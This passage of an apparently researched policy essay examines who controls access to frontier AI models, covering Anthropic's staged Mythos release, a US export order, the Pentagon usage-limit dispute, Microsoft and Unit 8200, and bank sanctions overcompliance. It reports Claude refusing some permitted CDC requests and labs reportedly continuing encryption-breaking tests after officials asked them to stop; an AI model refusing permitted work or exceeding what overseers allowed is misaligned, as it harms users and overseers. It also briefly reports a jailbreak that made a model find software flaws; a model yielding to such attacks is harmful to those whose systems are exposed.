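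The offer shows that one lab cannot keep a capability from a continent for long if a competitor has something similar and wants to sell it. Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. Still, a few months matter in security, because whoever gets the model first can patch first. Europe's substitute also came from an American lab, OpenAI, and about six weeks after the offer the US government asked OpenAI to restrict its next model. The EU had no comparable supplier of its own, since the French company Mistral was far behind.

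Anthropic partly relented at the end of May. It told the Commission that ENISA could join Glasswing, which would make ENISA the first EU agency with access to Mythos, according to people familiar with the matter cited in Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026).

### What Anthropic disclosed about its choices

On 2 June Anthropic announced that it was adding about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, roughly twice the size of the expansion that the White House had opposed. Anthropic said it had first spent several weeks working with existing partners, the security industry, maintainers of open-source software and the US government.

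Anthropic said publicly that every new partner maintained software on which a successful attack could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It gave weight to industries underrepresented in the first group, such as power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. Many of the new partners were vendors whose code other organisations, including governments, rely on. Each also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access.

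This standard is sensible for protecting the largest number of people, and it does not depend on nationality, but in practice it favours big countries and global suppliers. Belgium has about 12 million people, so an attack on a power company that serves only Belgians could not affect anywhere near 100 million people, however badly it hurt Belgium. Anthropic applied the figure to most partners rather than all, so such a company might still have received access. But it could not know its chances, because Anthropic did not explain when it made exceptions.

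Anthropic also did not name the new partners or the countries. A company might reasonably keep its partners' names secret, since attackers could use them to learn whose software was under repair. That argument is weaker for a list of 15 countries. Anthropic did not disclose its security requirements, how an organisation could apply or appeal, or whether American officials had removed anyone from the list. The last omission matters most for deciding who was responsible, because "close collaboration" could mean that the White House heard about the plan and dropped its objection, or that it approved every name.

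On the same day, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on advanced AI innovation and security. It set up a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities and a way for labs to cooperate with the government before releasing their most capable models. Mayer Brown described this cooperation as voluntary. Anthropic had been working with several departments on the approach since April, but ten days after the signing, the government used compulsion against the company.

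### The order of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released the next version of Mythos to the public as Fable 5 and, with fewer safeguards, to a small number of Glasswing partners as Mythos 5. Researchers at Amazon then found a *jailbreak* (a way of getting round a model's safeguards) that made Fable identify software flaws it should have declined to look for. The government learned of their report. At 5:21pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter signed by the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick.

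Commerce normally controls an item by adding it to public rules, often after inviting comments. It can act faster by privately sending one company an *is-informed letter*, which immediately requires that company to have a licence for a particular kind of transaction. Commerce has this power under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018.

Lutnick cited two provisions. One lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other deals with the risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. But the letter required a licence for access by any foreign person, which includes every company incorporated outside the United States and everyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. Mayer Brown's lawyers thought the models' reported capabilities gave a factual basis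 for concern about foreign intelligence services, but they found no precedent for imposing a worldwide rule because of that concern.

Anthropic could not check nationality in time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Rozenshtein (2026) pointed out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that controls covering the company's own foreign staff could lock out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

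The two sides gave conflicting accounts of what led to the letter. David Sacks, until recently the White House's chief adviser on AI, said that the jailbreak gave users a working cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix or withdraw Fable. A senior official accused the company of "recklessness" in FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, and claimed that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was at a wellness retreat while the government was trying to reach him. A source close to Anthropic denied both the refusal and the retreat, and said that officials offered no details in their first call and asked the company to take Fable down within 90 minutes.

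Lutnick's letter did not settle the matter because it gave no specifics about the danger. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read and repair some code. The company later checked whether other models could do what the Amazon report described. In one case, Fable had written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every other model Anthropic tried could do the same, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. FOX Business, by contrast, reported that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the full hacking abilities of the stronger model.

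Anthropic's version is more detailed and easier to check, since it names the models the company used. But Anthropic also had an obvious interest in the result. The government's case is harder to believe because it didn't respond, though it could have described the danger in general terms without publishing the jailbreak.

Anthropic objected to the order because it followed no transparent process set by statute, not because the company opposed government control as such. Days before the letter arrived, Amodei had published an essay arguing that the government should be able to block a model if outside assessors found its risks unacceptable.

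### Is using a hosted model an export?

If an American company gives controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States, the law may treat this as an export to that person's home country. Lawyers call this a *deemed export*. The rule applies when the company "releases" technology or source code. If answering a prompt releases neither, Commerce could not use the rule to stop foreigners in the United States from using Fable.

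Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* makes the case against Commerce. A user types a question and gets an answer but never sees the model's weights, design or source code. In a 2016 rule, the department's export bureau explained that a brief look at an item is not necessarily a release, and neither is potential access that reveals nothing about the underlying technology. The bureau had also treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules, and it is hard to see why using a model remotely would be different.

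Commerce could reply that customers can copy a model by distillation, so giving them access would amount to handing over the technology slowly. The essay responds by comparing distillation to reverse-engineering ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and convert it into object code for computers to run. A skilled engineer can sometimes recover source code from object code, yet the rules expressly exclude object code from deemed exports. It would be odd to treat the laborious copying of a model more strictly.

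That comparison has become less persuasive. If the American security agencies were right in September about the scale of Chinese distillation, copying a model is much more practical than the essay supposes. But this is a better argument for changing the rules than for reading the existing ones as if they already covered remote access. The House of Representatives seemed to agree that they did not, since it passed the Remote Access Security Act in January to bring it under export controls.

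Rozenshtein proposed a narrower theory. The rules define technology as information needed to develop or use controlled items, which include some equipment and software for cyberattacks. If Fable explained to a foreign user how to build such a tool, the answer might be controlled technology, and Anthropic would clearly have released it. This theory could justify banning certain answers. To justify barring all foreigners from using Fable, Commerce would need to show that Anthropic's filters could not catch the dangerous answers, a point the two sides disputed. Lutnick's letter also imposed the licence on the models as a whole, without identifying the controlled items they would help anyone develop or use.

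The Treasury's sanctions powers do cover some cloud services, but they come from a different statute, which exempts "informational materials" such as books and films. A model's answers may well qualify. Legion LegalTech, the customer that sued on 23 June, also made this argument against the Commerce order. Commerce withdrew the order a week after the suit, which left a court little reason to rule on any of these questions.

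Taken together, the arguments favour Legion on the law as it stood in June. The government's theory was possible, and even Rozenshtein, a critic of the order, thought its legal framework at least plausible on its face. But the theory required Commerce to depart from its own published opinions without announcing a change of position.

### The models return, on terms

Commerce relaxed the order in a second letter on 26 June. It allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", including their foreign employees, and let Anthropic's foreign staff use the model again. *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026) reports that more than 100 companies and government agencies were approved. Fable 5, the version with more safeguards, remained blocked.

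*Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that about 200 firms had access to some version of Mythos earlier in June. The group approved for Mythos 5 was smaller and entirely American. Anthropic had chosen its 150 new partners by how much harm an attack on them could cause, regardless of where they were. Commerce added a nationality requirement, so foreign partners that had met Anthropic's criterion had to wait for Mythos 5. They presumably kept the older Mythos Preview, since Anthropic said the order did not affect its other models.

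On 30 June Commerce withdrew the order completely, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, at the cost of flagging more harmless requests during ordinary coding. It also made four commitments to the government:

- early access to important new models and their safeguards, so that officials can test both before release
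- quick warnings about serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse
- staff and computing power for joint research
- work on a voluntary security standard for the whole industry

Some of this continued earlier cooperation, and it is unclear which parts, if any, the government demanded in return for lifting the order. Anthropic had reasons to accommodate the government. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, noted that investors would worry about a government that could turn off the company's products whenever it liked.

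Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to CyberScoop. The voluntary process that the President had set up four weeks earlier did not require labs to get such approval. When Anthropic announced that the controls had ended, it also said it was still coordinating with the government about providing Mythos 5 to its remaining American and foreign partners. Washington therefore still had a say in which foreign organisations got the model after the legal requirement had ended.

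### Europe and the kill switch

Rozenshtein called the June order a "global kill switch". American officials sent one letter on a Friday afternoon, and within hours Europeans lost a service they were paying for. In May MEPs had complained mainly that a company would not share its model, but by July they were also worried that a government could cut off access to one.

Parliament's internal market committee held its second hearing on 14 July. White reports in *MEPs question Anthropic's EU standing, discuss digital sovereignty* that the committee had asked for Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of public policy, but the company sent Donny Greenberg, a member of its technical staff. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch MEP, took this as proof that Anthropic "doesn't care about Europe". Dirk Gotink, who is also Dutch, said the order had shown that the transatlantic partnership might be less solid than Europeans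 had assumed. Greenberg conceded that the past month had added "geopolitical complexity". He said Anthropic would work with the US government on a framework that customers and governments abroad could predict.

His answer was honest that the decision lay with Commerce. Anthropic could promise Europeans that it would argue for stable access, but it could not guarantee access, because a letter from Commerce would override any contract. Sandro Gozi, another MEP, had already concluded in May that Europe should not depend on foreign companies to understand its weaknesses. His advice is sound, but Europe would need years to follow it.

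The Commission tried a quicker approach in its newly published action plan on cybersecurity and AI. Lucilla Sioli, the director of the AI Office, said the plan included a blueprint for organising access to models and choosing trusted users. If labs accept it, European officials would help decide which European organisations get access first. The AI Office also gained its enforcement powers under the AI Act on 2 August, and Regnier had said in May that the Commission would use them to obtain Mythos if necessary. Those powers would help officials examine a model's safety, which is different from giving a European bank the right to use it.

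### From July to December

Staged access became more common over the following months and spread beyond Anthropic. In September OpenAI said it would release its Astra model broadly but limit the model's strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). At the end of that month six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed a White House accord on AI safety. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) described its commitments as voluntary. They centred on independent audits and internal controls, so the accord did not make up for the lack of a law on who may have a model.

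On 30 November Anthropic went further on its own. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced a pause on the general release of new frontier models until the company's filters against misuse improve. In December 2026 the public in supported countries could still use the models Anthropic had already released, subject to the ownership rule, but anything newer and stronger would stay inside the company or go to people it selected. The pause applies to the public in every country. The longer it lasts, the more it matters whom Anthropic selects, and the company has set no end date.

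On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the mathematics that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models. They had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". They kept their methods secret. They also said they were strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. These safeguards restrict what customers can do with the models.

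There is a good case for this. Security researchers commonly warn the people who can fix a flaw before they tell the world, and the companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. But people in every country rely on the same cryptography, and the government that the labs consulted also runs the NSA, which might want to use such a flaw for spying before others repair it. The companies did not say in their statement whether they had told any other government. On the evidence so far, the NSA put defence first. On 2 December it urged operators of secret American systems to change their encryption at once. *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute* (Constantin, 2026), citing Axios, reported that the agency warned the public sooner than the labs had expected.

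The same report described a good deal of government control that the public had not known about. Officials asked the labs to pause their work on breaking encryption, and it was unclear whether all of them did. But The Brussels Times' *Leading AI companies identify weaknesses in internet safety* (2026) reported that both companies kept testing after officials had asked them to stop expanding the research. The NSA also reviewed unreleased models more thoroughly than anyone had disclosed, and the administration had rejected or pulled back several of them. Jim VandeHei of Axios compared this to a secret regulatory regime. If he is right, the government may be holding back some models that labs appear to be withholding out of caution.

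### Did government involvement make the selection more legitimate?

The US government had a better claim than Anthropic to decide which foreigners could use a dangerous American technology. Voters choose the President, Congress has given the executive branch power over exports, and courts can review how it uses that power. The government may also know things about hostile states that a company cannot. Anyone who thinks a private firm should not conduct foreign policy should want the government to have some part in these decisions.

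The June order was a poor example of what they should welcome. Commerce sent it privately, and the public could read the letter only after Bloomberg published it on 16 June. Commerce did not explain in the letter which military-intelligence uses it feared. The order also singled out one firm, and officials reportedly had no plans to impose similar controls on models with comparable hacking abilities. The Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated the blow to a company that his department had already blacklisted. Just Security noted speculation that the government was targeting Anthropic for that reason, in which case the order had little to do with protecting anyone.

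Officials can answer some of this criticism. Commerce thought it was facing an emergency, and attackers might have learned the jailbreak from a detailed public notice. Two weeks later, the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, which suggests that Washington was worried about the technology as well as the company. The order also lasted only 18 days. But the emergency does not explain why Commerce published no standard afterwards. Mayer Brown's lawyers pointed to an existing tool, a temporary category in the control list, where Commerce could have set out the technical features that concerned it. Every lab would then have known the rule, and Anthropic's competitors would have had to follow it too.

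The "trusted partners" letter had the same fault. Commerce approved more than 100 organisations without publishing a criterion, whereas Anthropic had published one, though a thin one, for its 150. From an American voter's point of view, the selection gained some authority when the government took over, because a public official was now responsible for it, but it became harder to question on its merits.

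For people abroad, even that gain is doubtful. A hospital in Porto has no vote for the US President or on Anthropic's board. The European Commission could negotiate with Anthropic and, from August, enforce European law against it, but it has no such power over the US Commerce Department. Europeans might still benefit if American officials kept Mythos from criminals who would otherwise attack them, but that argument depends on results, and the US government has released nothing that would let Europeans judge them.

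Legion LegalTech could sue in June because Commerce had put its demand in a letter and Anthropic had told its customers about it. A customer that loses access to a model because of a confidential NSA review may never learn that there was a decision to challenge.

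## Refusing military uses that the law allows

Anthropic's ownership ban and its handling of Mythos both concerned who could become a customer. The Pentagon was already using Claude, and its dispute with Anthropic was about what it could do with the model. Anthropic insisted on two limits that no law required, and the US government responded by trying to end all of the company's federal business. A few months earlier, Microsoft had switched off services that an Israeli military intelligence unit was using.

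### What the Pentagon had agreed to

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it for top-secret work, and in July 2025 awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. According to *Who Governs the Machine?*, Fried's report for the Hudson Institute think tank, Anthropic was the first lab the government allowed to run models on its classified networks.

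The usage policy for the military was looser than the one for ordinary customers. In its account of the undisputed facts, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) lists foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection among the permitted uses. But the policy had always prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans" and "lethal autonomous warfare", which roughly means letting software choose and attack human targets by itself. The surveillance limit protected only Americans, so it would not have stopped the military from using Claude to watch another country's population.

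Both limits existed only as written terms. Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude or block a forbidden request. Claude Gov, the military version of the model, gave prompts a risk score, but Anthropic had no access to the scores and had to trust the Pentagon to observe the limits.

### "Any lawful use"

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its AI platform, and asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two, on surveillance and autonomous weapons. On 9 January 2026 the Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

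Anthropic had a different reason for each limit. It thought Claude was too unreliable to run lethal weapons without a human, given the harm a mistake could do. This was a supplier's judgment about its own product and could change as models improve. The argument about surveillance was more political, because Anthropic was objecting to what the law allowed. It believed that AI made kinds of surveillance possible that "existing law was not written to address". For example, American agencies have bought phone-location data from commercial brokers without a warrant, and a model could combine many such purchases into a detailed picture of millions of people.

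The Pentagon denied wanting either use. Its spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that mass surveillance of Americans was illegal and that the department did not want autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", as quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If he was right, neither side had planned the uses they were fighting over. They still disagreed about who would decide whether a particular use fell into either category.

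Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called the company's concerns "understandable" but said that other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5pm on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage military systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Claude was a danger to the military and the second that it was essential.

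Amodei refused on 26 February. He accepted that the Pentagon "makes military decisions", and had repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then ordered the designation and barred anyone who did business with the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, that ban would have stopped an army boot supplier from using Claude to answer customers' emails. Within hours OpenAI announced its own deal to supply the Pentagon.

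### Two designations and two courts

Hegseth signed the formal papers on 3 March. He used two laws that Anthropic had to challenge in different courts, which is why it has both won and lost.

| | Section 3252 of the defence code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system | Sabotage or otherwise "manipulate" a product |
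| Where Anthropic sued | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| Result | Set aside on 27 August 2026 | Upheld on 25 September 2026 |

The first ruling came in the San Francisco case, where Judge Rita Lin issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March, a temporary order that put things back as they had been before 27 February. She called the government's conduct "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree*. Her order left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude and buy from someone else.

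Lin's final ruling in August made the injunction's reasoning permanent and added to it. To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's actions would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for those actions. The government could still win by proving that it would have acted the same way without the speech.

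In its defence, the government pointed out that it acted only after Anthropic had refused the contract term, but Lin was unconvinced. The limits had been in place for two years without anyone at the Pentagon calling them a security risk. The designation rested on a four-page memo by Emil Michael, an under secretary, who wrote that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract, saying "we are very close here". Lin thought it unlikely that Michael believed he was writing to a saboteur.

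Anthropic also rebutted the memo's technical claims. Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic submitted evidence that a model does not change once it is installed on the Pentagon's systems, and that the company cannot access it there. A new version has to replace the old one completely, after the Pentagon and its cloud providers have tested it. The government offered nothing to contradict this. It also conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's ban on contractors' private dealings with Anthropic.

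Lin held that Section 3252 deals with covert sabotage by an adversary, so it did not apply to a company that openly insisted on contract terms. She also found that the government had denied Anthropic a fair chance to respond before punishing it.

The appeals court in Washington was more deferential from the start. On 8 April it refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. The judges thought that having courts manage how the military obtained AI during a conflict would be worse than a "relatively contained" financial loss to one company, according to the part of the order reproduced in the Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026).

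Far more outside briefs supported Anthropic than the government. The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists briefs for Anthropic from 149 former judges, former heads of the armed services, Catholic theologians, and employees of OpenAI and Google, among others. It lists one for the government, from Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute.

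Anthropic nevertheless lost by two votes to one on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the 2018 law covers the risk that any person may manipulate a product to deny its function, even with good intentions. The definition, he wrote, "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The lack of a hidden switch did not help Anthropic, because the company shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and the military can't keep using old models for ever. On free speech, Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) also reports that the majority agreed that the Constitution protects Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety, but found that Hegseth had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term.

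Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She argued that "manipulate" appears in the statute beside words like "sabotage" and so should mean something deceptive, which would exclude a supplier that states its restrictions openly and enforces them honestly. She also worried that any company replacing Anthropic would know that refusing a demand might get it labelled a national security threat. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that she had called Hegseth's decision "spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May.

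The two rulings conflict less than they seem to. The statutes define the risk differently, and the Washington majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower statute. The rulings are harder to reconcile on free speech, although Lin was also judging the President's order and Hegseth's ban on contractors. The majority was probably right that Anthropic's refusal started the dispute. But Lin's account explains why the housing finance regulator had to stop using Claude, which a wish for reliable military software does not.

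The majority's reading of "manipulate" is also very broad. Every lab trains its models to refuse some requests, so on this reading nearly any lab could qualify as a supply-chain risk, and the Secretary could choose which to exclude. Anthropic similarly objected when it asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, saying the ruling gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

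The court had not announced a decision on that request by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The designation stands in the meantime.

### Does a supplier's limit amount to a veto?

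Hegseth made the government's argument easy to dismiss by framing it in terms of arrogance and betrayal. Fried's calmer version deserves an answer.

The terms "autonomous weapon" and "mass surveillance" are vague. A ship's gun that fires by itself at incoming missiles is autonomous in one sense, and so is a drone that picks out one truck from a convoy that a commander has approved for attack. Searching the phone records of 500 Americans with links to a terrorist suspect may or may not count as mass surveillance. Democracies usually leave such questions to legislatures, courts and military commanders. If a contract leaves them to the supplier, its executives gain a say in military operations without any authority from voters.

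The problem grows with the number of suppliers. An operation that uses models from three labs might comply with two sets of rules and break the third, and officers might discover this during a crisis. As armed forces come to depend on AI, a supplier that can withdraw it also gains bargaining power, even if it never does so. On this view, it doesn't matter whether Anthropic's limits were wise. Hegseth could have agreed with both and still objected to Anthropic having the final authority to interpret them.

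The government had some evidence for its fears. Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's role in a sensitive operation. According to media reports in the court record, this was the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon the company had no objection to Claude's use in the operation.

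Anthropic's defenders reply that an elected government's right to decide how its army fights does not entitle it to any particular company's help. A supplier may turn down work, and the state may buy elsewhere. Hegseth himself said he had many other vendors. The Pentagon had also accepted these limits when it began using Claude and was now asking to change them.

Whether the reply works depends on whether the company refuses a contract, attaches conditions to it or withdraws service during an operation, because these actions have different consequences.

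Refusing a contract gives a company very little control over military decisions. The government's supporters mostly accept this. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, wrote that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. The argument would change if only one company could supply something essential, or if every capable lab refused at once. Then the state could not buy elsewhere, and the Defense Production Act would become a more serious option. In February 2026 the Pentagon had alternatives, though replacing a model already in use on classified networks would take months.

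Conditions within a contract are harder to judge. The state agrees to them, so nobody is taking a power away from elected officials, and an official who thinks a clause is too vague can ask for a definition or refuse to sign. But the person who signs the contract may not be the one who has to interpret it in combat, and the Pentagon may not even know the terms on which a contractor has bought Claude for its own products. The patchwork that Fried describes is a real drawback here.

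Much also depends on who settles disagreements. Anthropic has an ordinary contractual right if the Pentagon interprets a clause and the company can sue afterwards, but it has something close to a veto over an action if an officer has to call the company before taking it. Michael's account of the December meeting is therefore the most damaging evidence against Anthropic. Lin saw it as an offer to permit exceptions that would otherwise not exist. Both descriptions can be accurate, because an exception that depends on a phone call is more generous than an absolute ban but also puts an executive in the chain of decisions. Anthropic would have done better to agree on exceptions in advance or leave them to someone in government.

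The government's argument is strongest against a supplier that cuts off service during an operation. Soldiers may die if a system they rely on stops working, and they can't wait for a new contract. Katsas described this danger as "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly", as quoted in Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). But nothing in the California record shows that Anthropic had done this or could do it. It could decline to provide the next version, but the Pentagon would then have time to look for another supplier.

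A model can also refuse a task by itself because of how its maker trained it. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency, which was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and nobody suggested bad faith. A similar refusal in a command post could have much worse consequences. The Pentagon tests each model before using it, which reduces the risk, but no test covers every situation. This is a good reason to want suppliers to disclose what they have trained their models to refuse, including suppliers that sign an "any lawful use" clause, since their models can refuse tasks too.

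So the Pentagon had a reasonable case for not renewing Anthropic's contract and for insisting that no supplier approve operations in real time, but a much weaker case for treating two openly stated limits as a form of sabotage.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Microsoft cut off a military customer during a war. The customer was Unit 8200, the Israeli army's main signals intelligence unit, which is roughly comparable to the NSA. On 6 August 2025 the Guardian, the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call reported that the unit was using Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, to store recordings of millions of phone calls by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. Much of the data was in a Microsoft data centre in the Netherlands. Sources in the unit said that officers had used the recordings to help choose targets for air strikes.

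Microsoft had already looked into the Israeli military's use of its products after its own employees protested. In May 2025 it said it had found no evidence that anyone had used Azure or its AI tools to harm people in Gaza, but admitted that it could not see everything its customers did. The August report was much more specific, and within ten days Microsoft announced a second review and hired the law firm Covington & Burling to supervise it.

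The reviewers examined Microsoft's own records, including accounts, emails and internal messages, but did not open the unit's files, because Microsoft promises customers that their data is private. On 25 September, the company's president, Brad Smith, announced that these records supported parts of the Guardian's report, including the military's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. He thanked the newspaper, whose sources had information that Microsoft could not access itself.

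Smith relied on Microsoft's standard terms of service, which he said forbid the use of its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. He did not claim that American, Israeli or European law required the company to act, so by Microsoft's own account the restriction was discretionary. European data-protection law might have applied to recordings stored in the Netherlands, but Microsoft did not give that as its reason.

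The decision was also narrow. Microsoft disabled certain subscriptions held by Israel's defence ministry, including their cloud storage and AI services. It did not end its relationship with the ministry, and Smith said the decision would not affect its work protecting Israel from cyberattacks. Other parts of the Israeli military remained customers.

Microsoft's decision to stop supplying the storage probably had little effect on surveillance. The Guardian reported that Unit 8200 had moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the first article and, according to intelligence sources, planned to transfer them to Amazon's cloud service. Palestinians whose calls were recorded gained little beyond a public acknowledgement that part of the report was true.

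The vagueness argument made against Anthropic is weaker in Microsoft's case. "Mass surveillance of civilians" is no more precise than Anthropic's wording, but storing the calls of a large part of a population is about as clear an example as there is. The argument about interrupted service is stronger, because Israel was at war and Microsoft switched off working systems. The slow review reduced the danger of interruption, because the seven weeks between the article and Smith's announcement gave the unit time to move its data.

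### Refusing one's own government and refusing another

A company needs a better reason to obstruct its own elected government than to stop helping a foreign one. Hegseth had a point when he complained about "unelected tech executives", because the US government has a mandate from American voters and makes the laws under which Anthropic operates. An Israeli minister could not have made that point to Microsoft in the same way, since Israel's mandate comes from Israelis and an American company owes its government only what it has promised in a contract or must do under Israeli law.

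That mandate supports the Pentagon more on weapons than on surveillance. Voters choose a President partly to command the armed forces, but they also need some protection from the government they have chosen, which a limit on mass surveillance of Americans is meant to provide. Anthropic appointed itself to protect them, but it was not obviously overriding their wishes, since the Pentagon itself said such surveillance was illegal.

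In the Israeli case, the people under surveillance were Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank, who do not vote in Israel's national elections and so had no way to object through Israeli democracy. This makes Microsoft's intervention easier to defend, although the Palestinians had not chosen Microsoft either. They depended on leaks, journalists and protesting employees to get the company to investigate.

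Refusing to serve a foreign military is more like making foreign policy. In 2025, Microsoft withdrew a service from Israel's military while the United States was arming Israel, and the US government had not asked it to do so. If many suppliers did this together, it would begin to resemble an embargo that no government had declared. Microsoft's decision was too small for that, and a competitor could replace the service.

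The two governments also had very different means of responding. The US government could ban Anthropic from federal work and threaten to commandeer its product, and in June it used export controls against the company over a separate matter. Anthropic told the California court that the February and March measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue. Israel's most practical response to Microsoft was to move its data elsewhere, and according to the Guardian it had done so before Smith's announcement.

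## Banks that apply sanctions more widely than the law

Microsoft and Anthropic refused lawful uses of their products for reasons of their own. Banks turn away lawful business far more often, usually because they fear the US government. They have done so long enough that researchers have measured some of the damage and governments have tried several remedies.

### How a bank comes to enforce foreign policy

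Officials can't watch every payment that might break American sanctions, so they leave much of this monitoring to banks. The largest banks check wire transfers against the Treasury's lists and block any that match. Verdier notes that this suits the government, which can easily punish these banks and doesn't have to build the checking systems itself.

American sanctions also reach foreign banks through the dollar. A bank in Paris that sends dollars to Dubai usually needs a *correspondent bank*, which holds accounts for other banks and passes payments between them. For dollars, this is often a bank in New York. If the payment breaks American sanctions, prosecutors can argue that the Paris bank caused the New York bank to violate them. In 2014 the French bank BNP Paribas paid $8.9 billion over payments involving Iran, Cuba, Sudan and other countries under sanctions. Few international banks can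 avoid this risk by giving up dollars. In September 2024 almost 84% of trade-finance transactions on SWIFT, the main messaging network for international payments, were in dollars, according to *A Private-Sector Perspective on the Sanctions–Industrial Complex* (2025), a sanctions lawyer's chapter in a volume edited by Joy Gordon.

The United States can also use *secondary sanctions*, which threaten to cut a foreign firm off from the American market if it deals with a sanctions target, even when the deal has no connection to the United States.

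A company with a lawful order from Tehran for medicine still needs a bank, and probably several, as well as an insurer and a shipper. If one of them refuses, the medicine may not arrive. Alena Douhan, the UN Special Rapporteur on unilateral coercive measures, makes this point about humanitarian supplies in general in *Secondary sanctions, civil and criminal penalties for circumvention of sanctions regimes* (2022). She is an independent expert who reports on sanctions that states impose without Security Council authorization. Even if the Treasury has permitted the sale, whether it goes ahead depends on how compliance officers read that permission.

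### Three ways of going too far

An American sanction typically forbids certain dealings with certain people, and it binds only certain firms. Each of Verdier's three forms of overcompliance goes beyond one of these limits.

A firm may refuse dealings that a sanction permits. In November 2020 the Trump administration barred Americans from trading the publicly traded securities of firms that it called Communist Chinese military companies. These included the consumer electronics company Xiaomi. The ban covered only securities, but some companies also ended unrelated business with the designated firms. Xiaomi challenged its designation in court, and the Biden administration later removed it from the list.

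A firm may also refuse people whom the sanctions don't cover. The chapter in Gordon's volume describes an American payments company whose terms of service name 30 "sanctioned" countries and regions, though only seven were under sanctions broad enough to forbid the service. The company denied service to Ethiopia, a country of 120 million people, because the Treasury had listed three people and two organisations there. According to the chapter, such lists usually come from confusing sanctions on a whole country with sanctions on a few people in it, a mistake that technology organisations have made too.

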